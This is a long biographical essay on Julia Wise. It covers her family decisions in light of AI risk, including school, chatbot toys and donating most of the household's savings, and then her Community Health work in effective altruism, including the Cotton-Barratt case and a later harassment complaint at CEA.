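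Wise treats the effect of big personal decisions on work that might influence how AI turns out as a separate question. She accepts that some people will make these decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, and that others will care more about the work than about a fulfilling private life. She doesn't really believe the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, "especially for mothers", but she thinks it would be corrosive if people in a field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. She compromises by spending a lot of money on childcare.

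She returned to the subject in *Some hardworking dads in EA* (2025), which gives examples of couples who deliberately decided who would do what. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and has seven children, and Wise understands that Greaves's partner did more of the parenting. At an EA meeting in New Zealand, two fathers stood at the back of the lecture theatre with babies in carriers while the mothers listened to the talks. Kaufman looks after the children alone when Wise travels for work.

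One commenter, Thomas Kwa, suggested that a shared commitment to doing good might lead couples in EA to divide parenting more efficiently. Wise had no reason to think EA couples put women's careers first more often than similarly educated couples elsewhere, and said that women in EA still usually do more of the parenting. Her examples show that other arrangements are possible, but in most of these families one parent's ambitious job depends on the other parent, or paid help, covering the hours at home.

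### School and chatbots

Wise's children go to the local public school. In *Why we're still doing normal school* she writes that schools are preparing children "essentially for 2019", which she finds pretty absurd. In her dream world, a good tutor would teach them at the right level, with plenty of time outdoors. But her older children like to spend their free time with other children, who are at school. Remote lessons during the pandemic had already made her doubt that they would be happier at home.

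Someone would also have to give up a job to teach her children, and Wise notes that people who argue for children's autonomy seldom mention this. At a LessWrong gathering, someone told her about people who hope to marry a woman with a physics doctorate and then expect her to give up work for the children. A good tutor would probably cost much more than any nanny the family has had. Wise says she would look harder at alternatives if the local school suited her children less well.

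These reasons hold whether or not the school's lessons turn out to be useful. The children will have had their friends even if the world changes, and if it stays normal they will have an ordinary education too. Much of what Wise wants them to learn is also worthwhile either way. If things go well, she expects AI to do most jobs better than people. The exceptions are perhaps live music and handmade art, which people may prefer from humans, and childcare, nursing and plumbing, where robots may not be good enough. So she makes room for planning projects, handling conflict, telling reliable information from unreliable, cooking, dancing and gardening. A person with no need to work could enjoy these, and someone with an ordinary job would be glad of them too.

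A parent of four sons commented on the 2024 essay that nobody could have advised them as a child to train for their present job, because it didn't exist. The commenter's own parents had let them spend hours at a computer from about 1988. This is a good argument against steering children too closely, but an awkward one for Wise, who restricts the technology that seems most likely to matter. Some parents she knows encourage their children to play with generative AI so that they grow up "AI-native". In 2024 she guessed that the risk of a child "falling in love with the AI or something" outweighed the benefit, though she suspected that in a few years it might be impossible to keep children away from it.

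Companies have since made it harder. According to Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), a wave of startups is building chatbots into dolls, action figures and robots meant as companions for children. Dana Suskind, who wrote a book on raising children in the age of AI, told UChicago News that children partly raised by perfectly responsive machines may come to expect the same of everybody, and never learn to deal with people who are inconsistent and have feelings of their own. Wise was more worried that AI would be too charming. Both concerns are about companions, so they apply less to tutoring, which is how one LessWrong parent's eight-year-old uses ChatGPT for maths and English. Wise could allow a tutor and still refuse chatbot toys, and if AI skills do turn out to matter, a child can probably learn them later.

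### Lewis and the bomb

Wise doesn't tell her children much about any of this. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, and a bit more about engineered diseases, but the children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they lived through. They worry more about climate change and pandas, which they hear about from other people. They will presumably hear about AI that way too as it becomes a more common subject.

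Wise herself draws on a passage C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948. He says that if an atomic bomb is going to destroy us all, it should "find us doing sensible and human things", such as working, bathing the children or playing darts, rather than huddled together thinking about bombs. Wise finds this useful but says it gives too little weight to the need to try hard to prevent such futures. Lewis was addressing people who could do almost nothing about the bomb, whereas some of her readers work on AI safety.

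One reader wondered what the hibakusha, the survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, would have thought of Lewis's passage, and suspected that many would call it badly oversimplified or wrong. Lewis advises people on how to spend the time before a bomb falls, but he offers much less to those who survive it. The reader was questioning whether Wise can safely assume that lives in a catastrophe will be reasonably happy, which she also left unaddressed when she set dystopia aside.

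Her advice to adults who worry about AI is practical. In *Advice to a new EA org employee* (2022), she describes what she told a friend who was joining an ambitious organisation whose staff expected powerful AI soon. She said the organisation "is not trying to guard you against burnout" and that the friend would have to decide how much protection to have. Work, housing, dating and friendship overlap for many people in such places, and a friend can become a manager within a year. She advised anyone with a history of bitter breakups or clashes with housemates to keep these parts of life more separate.

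Wise and colleagues later wrote that high-stakes projects are a heavy psychological burden and that thinking about future tragedies can be overwhelming. They added that conscientious people might have felt just as gloomy about climate change if they had never found EA. One EA Forum contributor went further in *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, arguing that an "apocalyptic mood" harms mental health and long-term planning, and that people have always been receptive to claims that the end is near. Wise also distrusts this mood, but she does let the risk affect her plans, most of all what she does with money.

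### Spending the savings

In 2025 Wise and Kaufman gave away 81% of their income, after giving about half for more than a decade. They gave about $143,000 and drew on their savings to do it. That is far less than they gave when Kaufman worked at Google, but a much larger share of a smaller income. Kaufman explains the decision in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026). He thinks people who have made fortunes from the AI boom will probably start giving soon, and that money spent now can help build organisations that are ready to use those donations. More importantly, he thinks there is only a short time to keep very powerful AI from being disastrous. Lately the couple have favoured political donations.

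Kaufman sees roughly three futures. If things go very badly, savings will be mostly useless and the couple will wish they had done more. If things go very well, the world will be so rich that they won't need the money. Their savings will buy them a better life only if AI turns out not to be that big a deal, and he thinks the chance of that is getting pretty small. So he wants to stop contributing to their retirement accounts as well.

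For 2028, he gives about 10% to disaster, 10% to a really good world and 35% to weird futures in which people are alive but things are not clearly good, and he warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers. That leaves 45% for a world that hasn't changed substantially by then. He had put the chance of upheaval in the two years before at only about 10%.

Savings might matter most if AI changes the world radically. One parent who replied to Wise's 2024 essay planned to leave the children a nest egg, reasoning that if human labour loses its value, people will no longer be able to rise through effort and those who own things will do best. Kaufman considers a bad future short of extinction the largest risk to the plan, but has trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would help much in it. That may be true of a collapse, but it is less convincing for a world that is stable, rich and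 very unequal.

Unlike most people, the couple can afford to be wrong. If they paid off their house, they would still have about $1 million. Together with rent from tenants, that would bring in around $100,000 a year. Their net worth rose by 18% in 2025, after inflation, because their retirement savings were in shares. One commenter with far smaller savings felt "slight anxiety" on reading the post, and wondered whether to build a more solid retirement plan before giving more. Kaufman's argument gives someone in that position little reason not to build the plan first.

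In her 2024 essay, Wise said she was trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper sings. She meant more hugs, more fun and more travel, even when it meant missing school. The family also got kittens. Giving away savings follows from the same idea, that there is less point in saving for a future that may be very short or very rich. But most of the money she gives up goes to strangers, and a dollar donated to a political campaign can't also pay for a trip.

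So far the two have not competed much, because what Wise recommends takes more time than money. By Kaufman's figures, holidays come out of about $1,000 a month that also covers clothes, phone bills and things for the children, while childcare alone costs $3,600. The extra donations came from savings, not daily spending. Still, once the stakes seemed high enough, the couple moved the line between their budgets a long way in a single year, much as Ajantaival had warned people with a limitless goal would do.

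They have not reorganised their whole lives around the danger. When a commenter asked why the family didn't plan to move to Australia or New Zealand in a pandemic, Kaufman answered that Boston was where he could do most to prevent one. He said he wouldn't move even if he could work from anywhere, because moving would help in only a small fraction of the bad futures, there are a lot of good ones, and "I really like living in Boston."

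## How has she handled harm and power in the community?

The overlap of work and friendship that Wise warned her friend about can lead to quarrels, and sometimes much worse. People in EA can take these problems to her and her colleagues on the Community Health team.

### What happens to a report

Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) explain in *Contact people for the EA community* that anyone with a problem in EA can write to one or all of the three contact people, anonymously if they prefer. The contact person asks what the reporter wants and talks through the options, which range from speaking privately to whoever caused the problem to banning them from CEA's conferences. The contact person may also suggest an HR department, a lawyer or the police. Some people decide they want nothing done unless more problems arise.

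The post gives fictionalised examples. In one, Marc leaves a conference meeting upset because Christopher harshly criticised his career choice. A contact person emails Christopher with Marc's permission, and Christopher replies with an apology. In another, Aisha reports that James made comments that came across as sexist, probably out of cluelessness, and wants no action unless others complain. Nobody else does, so the team takes no action, but it is glad she reported it.

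Reports like Aisha's matter because together they may reveal a pattern. Suppose a man makes six people uncomfortable and two of them tell someone. If they tell different local organisers, each organiser knows of only one awkward incident. If both tell the team, it can see the pattern, but somebody there has to put the reports together and act on them.

People who report a concern to the community health team say how confidential they want it to be, and the team asks permission before sharing anything. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) makes exceptions for legal duties and serious danger. The team may also have to pass on reports of misconduct by staff at its parent organisation.

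Confidentiality can be hard on the person complained about, who may hear only a vague accusation or none at all. Frida Sterling wrote in a comment that the team had speculated about her with people in her national group without contacting her, and that her work in EA stagnated for quite some time as a result. Low apologised for her bad experience and explained that the team sometimes doesn't have permission to speak to the person, or can't give details without identifying who complained.

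The team also has little power outside CEA's own programmes. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), by a Vox journalist who belongs to the movement, points out that EA is loose-knit, has no obvious hierarchy and is only partly under CEA's authority. The team can advise people elsewhere, if they ask in time. When someone mentioned sending the team a draft announcement, Wise replied that she had received it about 16 hours before publication. Her opinion was "don't hire someone with a fraud conviction for a finance or philanthropy role."

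Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health* says the team exists to help the community "fulfill its potential for impact". That aim is usually compatible with helping the person who complains, since people do better work where nobody mistreats them. The two aims can conflict when the complaint is about someone whose work the community values, or about CEA itself. According to Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person reporting a problem can ask the team to leave out a member who is friends with someone involved. A complaint about Wise can go to CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, or to the parent organisation. Neither arrangement gives a complainant anyone independent to turn to if the problem is CEA's leadership. Chana Messinger, a manager on the team, has agreed with critics that its role is not always clear, and said that some of the ambiguity is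 inherent in the work.

### Power among friends

Wise (2022) explains in *Power dynamics between people in EA* how ordinary requests become harder to refuse because EA is both a social circle and a profession. Organisations usually have rules for managers and grantmakers, but none for the person who decides whom to invite to a retreat, or who knows a grantmaker well enough to recommend someone. A junior person at lunch with senior people often feels as if they are at a job interview, and often they are being assessed. Others don't realise that anyone is assessing them. One reader who had just started a full-time EA project counted the guests at some social events and found that more than half were professional contacts.

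Power also shifts over time. Wise knows two people who have each hired the other. Another two, who worked together, decided against a casual relationship and were relieved they had when one later became the other's manager.

Much of her advice is for the person with more power, who should ask fewer favours, let junior colleagues speak first and thank them for disagreeing. Before starting a relationship, a couple should discuss whether it will stop one of them from applying for a job or a grant. Many people believe they can handle a relationship across power levels responsibly, and some are wrong, so Wise writes, "Don't treat your inside view as entirely reliable here." She also suggests asking a trusted person to keep an eye on the situation, and says that people who run organisations or grant programmes might decide not to date within EA at all.

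In one of Wise's cases, two people were considering a relationship, and one of them worked for a main funder of the field in which the other hoped to work. The funder required the senior person to withdraw from any decision about the junior one. Wise offered to help find other funders in case the junior person felt uncomfortable applying. The rule prevents favouritism, but a junior person who doesn't apply still loses a main source of money, while the senior one keeps their job.

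A commenter called Agrippa wanted the imbalances in EA to be less severe to begin with. Wise mostly takes them as given and asks people to behave well within them. Individual readers can act on that immediately, but it relies on the people who gain most from an imbalance to notice it.

She gives student organisers similar advice about unintended influence. If a group always serves vegan food, newcomers will assume that everyone in EA has to be vegan, though only about half the people in the EA survey are vegetarian or vegan. Wise isn't vegan herself but serves vegan food at EA dinners, and she admits she should explain this more clearly. On careers, some members may think students should stay at university and explore their options, while others think they should "drop out to urgently work on 2-person AI safety projects". Wise advises organisers to tell the group that its members hold both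 views, because otherwise the moderate advice can look like a front for the extreme version. Students who know about the disagreement are less likely to think the group expects them to leave university.

Wise has kept writing for people with little power. She posted a list of things to check about a job or internship in February 2024, a history of EA's diversity efforts in March 2025, and resources on good culture for group organisers in April 2026.

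### FTX and the reform project

The FTX collapse was a much larger failure of power. Wise posted about support for community members on 10 November 2022, the day before the exchange filed for bankruptcy. A week later she posted about the media attention. In April 2023 she and Ozzie Gooen asked for people with expertise in improving EA organisations, and in June they and Sam Donald reported on a reform project.

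On 9 November 2023 Wise published four posts on reform. One collected the views of staff at organisations whose leadership "went off the rails", and another covered whistleblowing and other ways to escalate a concern. The other two covered conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and further possible projects. The posts offered resources and suggestions, which Wise had no authority to make grantmakers or employers adopt. The most clearly documented reforms to be adopted were at CEA and its parent organisation, and they followed two cases of sexual misconduct.

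### The TIME article and Owen Cotton-Barratt

On 3 February 2023 TIME magazine published an article in which several women described sexual harassment at events with ties to EA. One said that an influential man in the movement had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn that she was expected to stay at his home, and that he made an explicit sexual remark when she arrived. TIME did not name him.

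In a reply written on its behalf, the team at the Centre for Effective Altruism objected that the article didn't accurately convey how the team, or EA more broadly, reacts to such behaviour. The team said it would be terrible to treat problems by "sweeping them under the rug". But Wise had known about this woman's complaint since 2021.

Shortly after the article came out, Wise told the board of Effective Ventures UK (EV UK), part of the umbrella organisation that housed CEA, that the man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sat on the board since 2020. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* that the incident was more than five years old and that he had resigned voluntarily on 11 February. They said that his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes.

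Wise published her own account below the statement. In 2021 she had asked the woman what steps she wanted, then spoken to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues. He apologised, and the woman wrote to Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated the help. Wise learned of a couple of other situations in which his behaviour towards women was questionable, though none seemed as serious to her. She wrote that "they formed a pattern" and that she should have taken it more seriously. A few months before the article, Cotton-Barratt told her he had made another woman uncomfortable. Wise did not contact that woman, which she now considers a mistake.

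Wise was also friends with Cotton-Barratt. They lived in different countries and were not close, but their families had spent time together. Wise told the woman this in 2021, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option, although the woman thought it unhealthy for EA that powerful people were so closely connected. Wise told her manager, Nicole Ross, only part of the story. She also told Toby Ord, who was then on the EV UK board, but she approached him as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute rather than as a board member.

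Wise based her 2022 post on power partly on this case. She advised readers to distrust their own view of a situation and ask someone else to look at it too, but during the same period she was handling a friend's case largely alone. Her advice was good, but she would have needed someone else to apply it to her.

One commenter asked whether anyone would have investigated Cotton-Barratt without the TIME article. Wise said she hoped she would eventually have recognised that there was more to do, but that she might not have. A critic replied that hope was no substitute for a process, and that the team should no longer be in a "high-trust position". Another commenter thought the main failure was CEA's, because no organisation should rely on one person for something this important. A third pointed out that EV UK was the umbrella organisation for Wise's employer, so she was judging a board member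 with formal authority over it. The commenter guessed that the board had little influence in practice, but still wanted someone outside that chain of authority to handle such cases.

These criticisms are mostly consistent with each other. Wise acted on the first complaint in a way the woman appreciated at the time, but she was much less thorough about protecting women who had not come to her.

### What the boards found and what the team changed

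In January 2024 EV's UK and US boards published their conclusions from an investigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, and that some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. They believed he had caused substantial harm, and banned him from EV's activities for two years from his resignation. They also found that in at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman after being asked to stop. He said this finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall picture was broadly accurate and called his actions "wrong and harmful".

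The boards concluded that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response. But the team had no formal way to handle the conflict of interest, no clear rule on when to alert the boards, and few checks on her decisions. It had also done too little to follow up with at least one of the women. The boards considered firing or suspending team members but decided that neither the intent nor the impact justified it.

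Outsiders can't check much of this. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, because witnesses had asked for anonymity, and the boards advised readers to give their summary less weight than a fuller account. The investigators also interviewed women who Wise already knew had had dealings with Cotton-Barratt, so they could easily have missed anyone she didn't know about.

Wise apologised again below the findings and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or hand over the case, and had told Cotton-Barratt more clearly what to change. She said the most important reform was that caseworkers now get more advice from one another, especially when a case involves someone powerful. On one recent case, two of them wrote up their proposals separately before comparing them. The caseworkers also meet monthly to check that they are following the new practices.

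Separate write-ups help because two people are less likely to overlook the same thing. If each has a 30% chance of missing something important and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit shrinks if they share an employer, a circle of friends or an opinion of the accused. Several people who knew Cotton-Barratt vouched for his character in the comments, but one reader objected that an acquaintance's favourable impression is weak evidence that a person has changed. In 2021, Wise's own impression of a friend had the same weakness.

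Another commenter suspected that the team was correcting its last mistake, like a gambler who wishes he had bet on 23, and asked what would have helped it notice the problem sooner. The team replied that second opinions had already proved useful in various cases.

Messinger, who oversaw the internal review, described it below the EV findings. The team spent dozens of hours on it and consulted seven outside professionals in fields such as HR and law. Some of the changes had begun before 2023, as the team grew. The changes add time to each case, so the team may handle fewer cases. Messinger planned to check whether the team's decisions were improving.

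In the same discussion, a reader called Tiresias asked whether the team ever speaks against the people who report to it. The team said it didn't want to discourage reports but couldn't promise never to act against someone who made one. Two people often have complaints about each other, and such a promise would favour whoever reported first. Tiresias then asked whether the team would act only over misconduct, or also against people it simply found unpleasant and unstable to deal with. The distinction matters because people who report harassment are often distressed and may not be at their best.

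### A complaint inside CEA

The review did not fully resolve how to handle cases involving EV's leadership. Messinger wrote that when the team took on such a case, it planned to ask someone outside EV for an independent view, though a suitable person might not always be willing.

Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, describes a case that CEA's Community Health team apparently could not take on. Fran organised conferences for CEA. By her account, a colleague wrote a document in November 2024, without her consent, that described a rape she had suffered outside work. He sent it to HR, the chief executive and three others, and at least 11 of about 50 employees eventually had access to it. One recipient told Fran privately, and she contacted the Community Health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, but CEA told it not to get involved in an HR issue.

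CEA began to investigate only in August 2025, after Fran went to its legal team. Outside counsel found that the document was harassment. CEA still expected her to share an office and attend events with the colleague who wrote it, so she resigned and appealed to the board. A second external investigator found that it was sexual harassment under UK law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague has since left CEA.

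Robinson, who had received the document, apologised publicly in March 2026 on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism and for his own part. He said staff had focused on the complaints the document was meant to raise and on following a standard HR process, and that overlooking its statements about her was a significant error. Fran replied that this made no sense to her, because the document's author had already sent it to people outside HR.

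Fran writes about the team, not about Wise, who probably became its head only that year. Keeping a second team out of a staff complaint can make sense, since two inquiries may interfere with each other. But HR and the chief executive had both read the document without acting on it, so the instruction kept out the colleagues most likely to see the problem. The team answers to CEA's management, so it can't overrule management's decisions.

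Fran also doubts that new policies will help. CEA had already rewritten its anti-harassment policy after the earlier case, and she concludes that "perhaps policies aren't the problem." Robinson partly agrees and says it would be naive to expect HR training to fix everything. Fran's case also casts doubt on relying on second opinions. If five readers each had a 30% chance of missing the problem and judged independently, all five would miss it about once in 400 times, yet none of the first five recipients reported it. Fran blames deference to the legal team and senior leaders, which would explain why the additional readers didn't help.

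She adds that more women than she can count have told her about harassment they never reported to the Community Health team. Even with better casework, the team can't detect a pattern in incidents that nobody reports to it.
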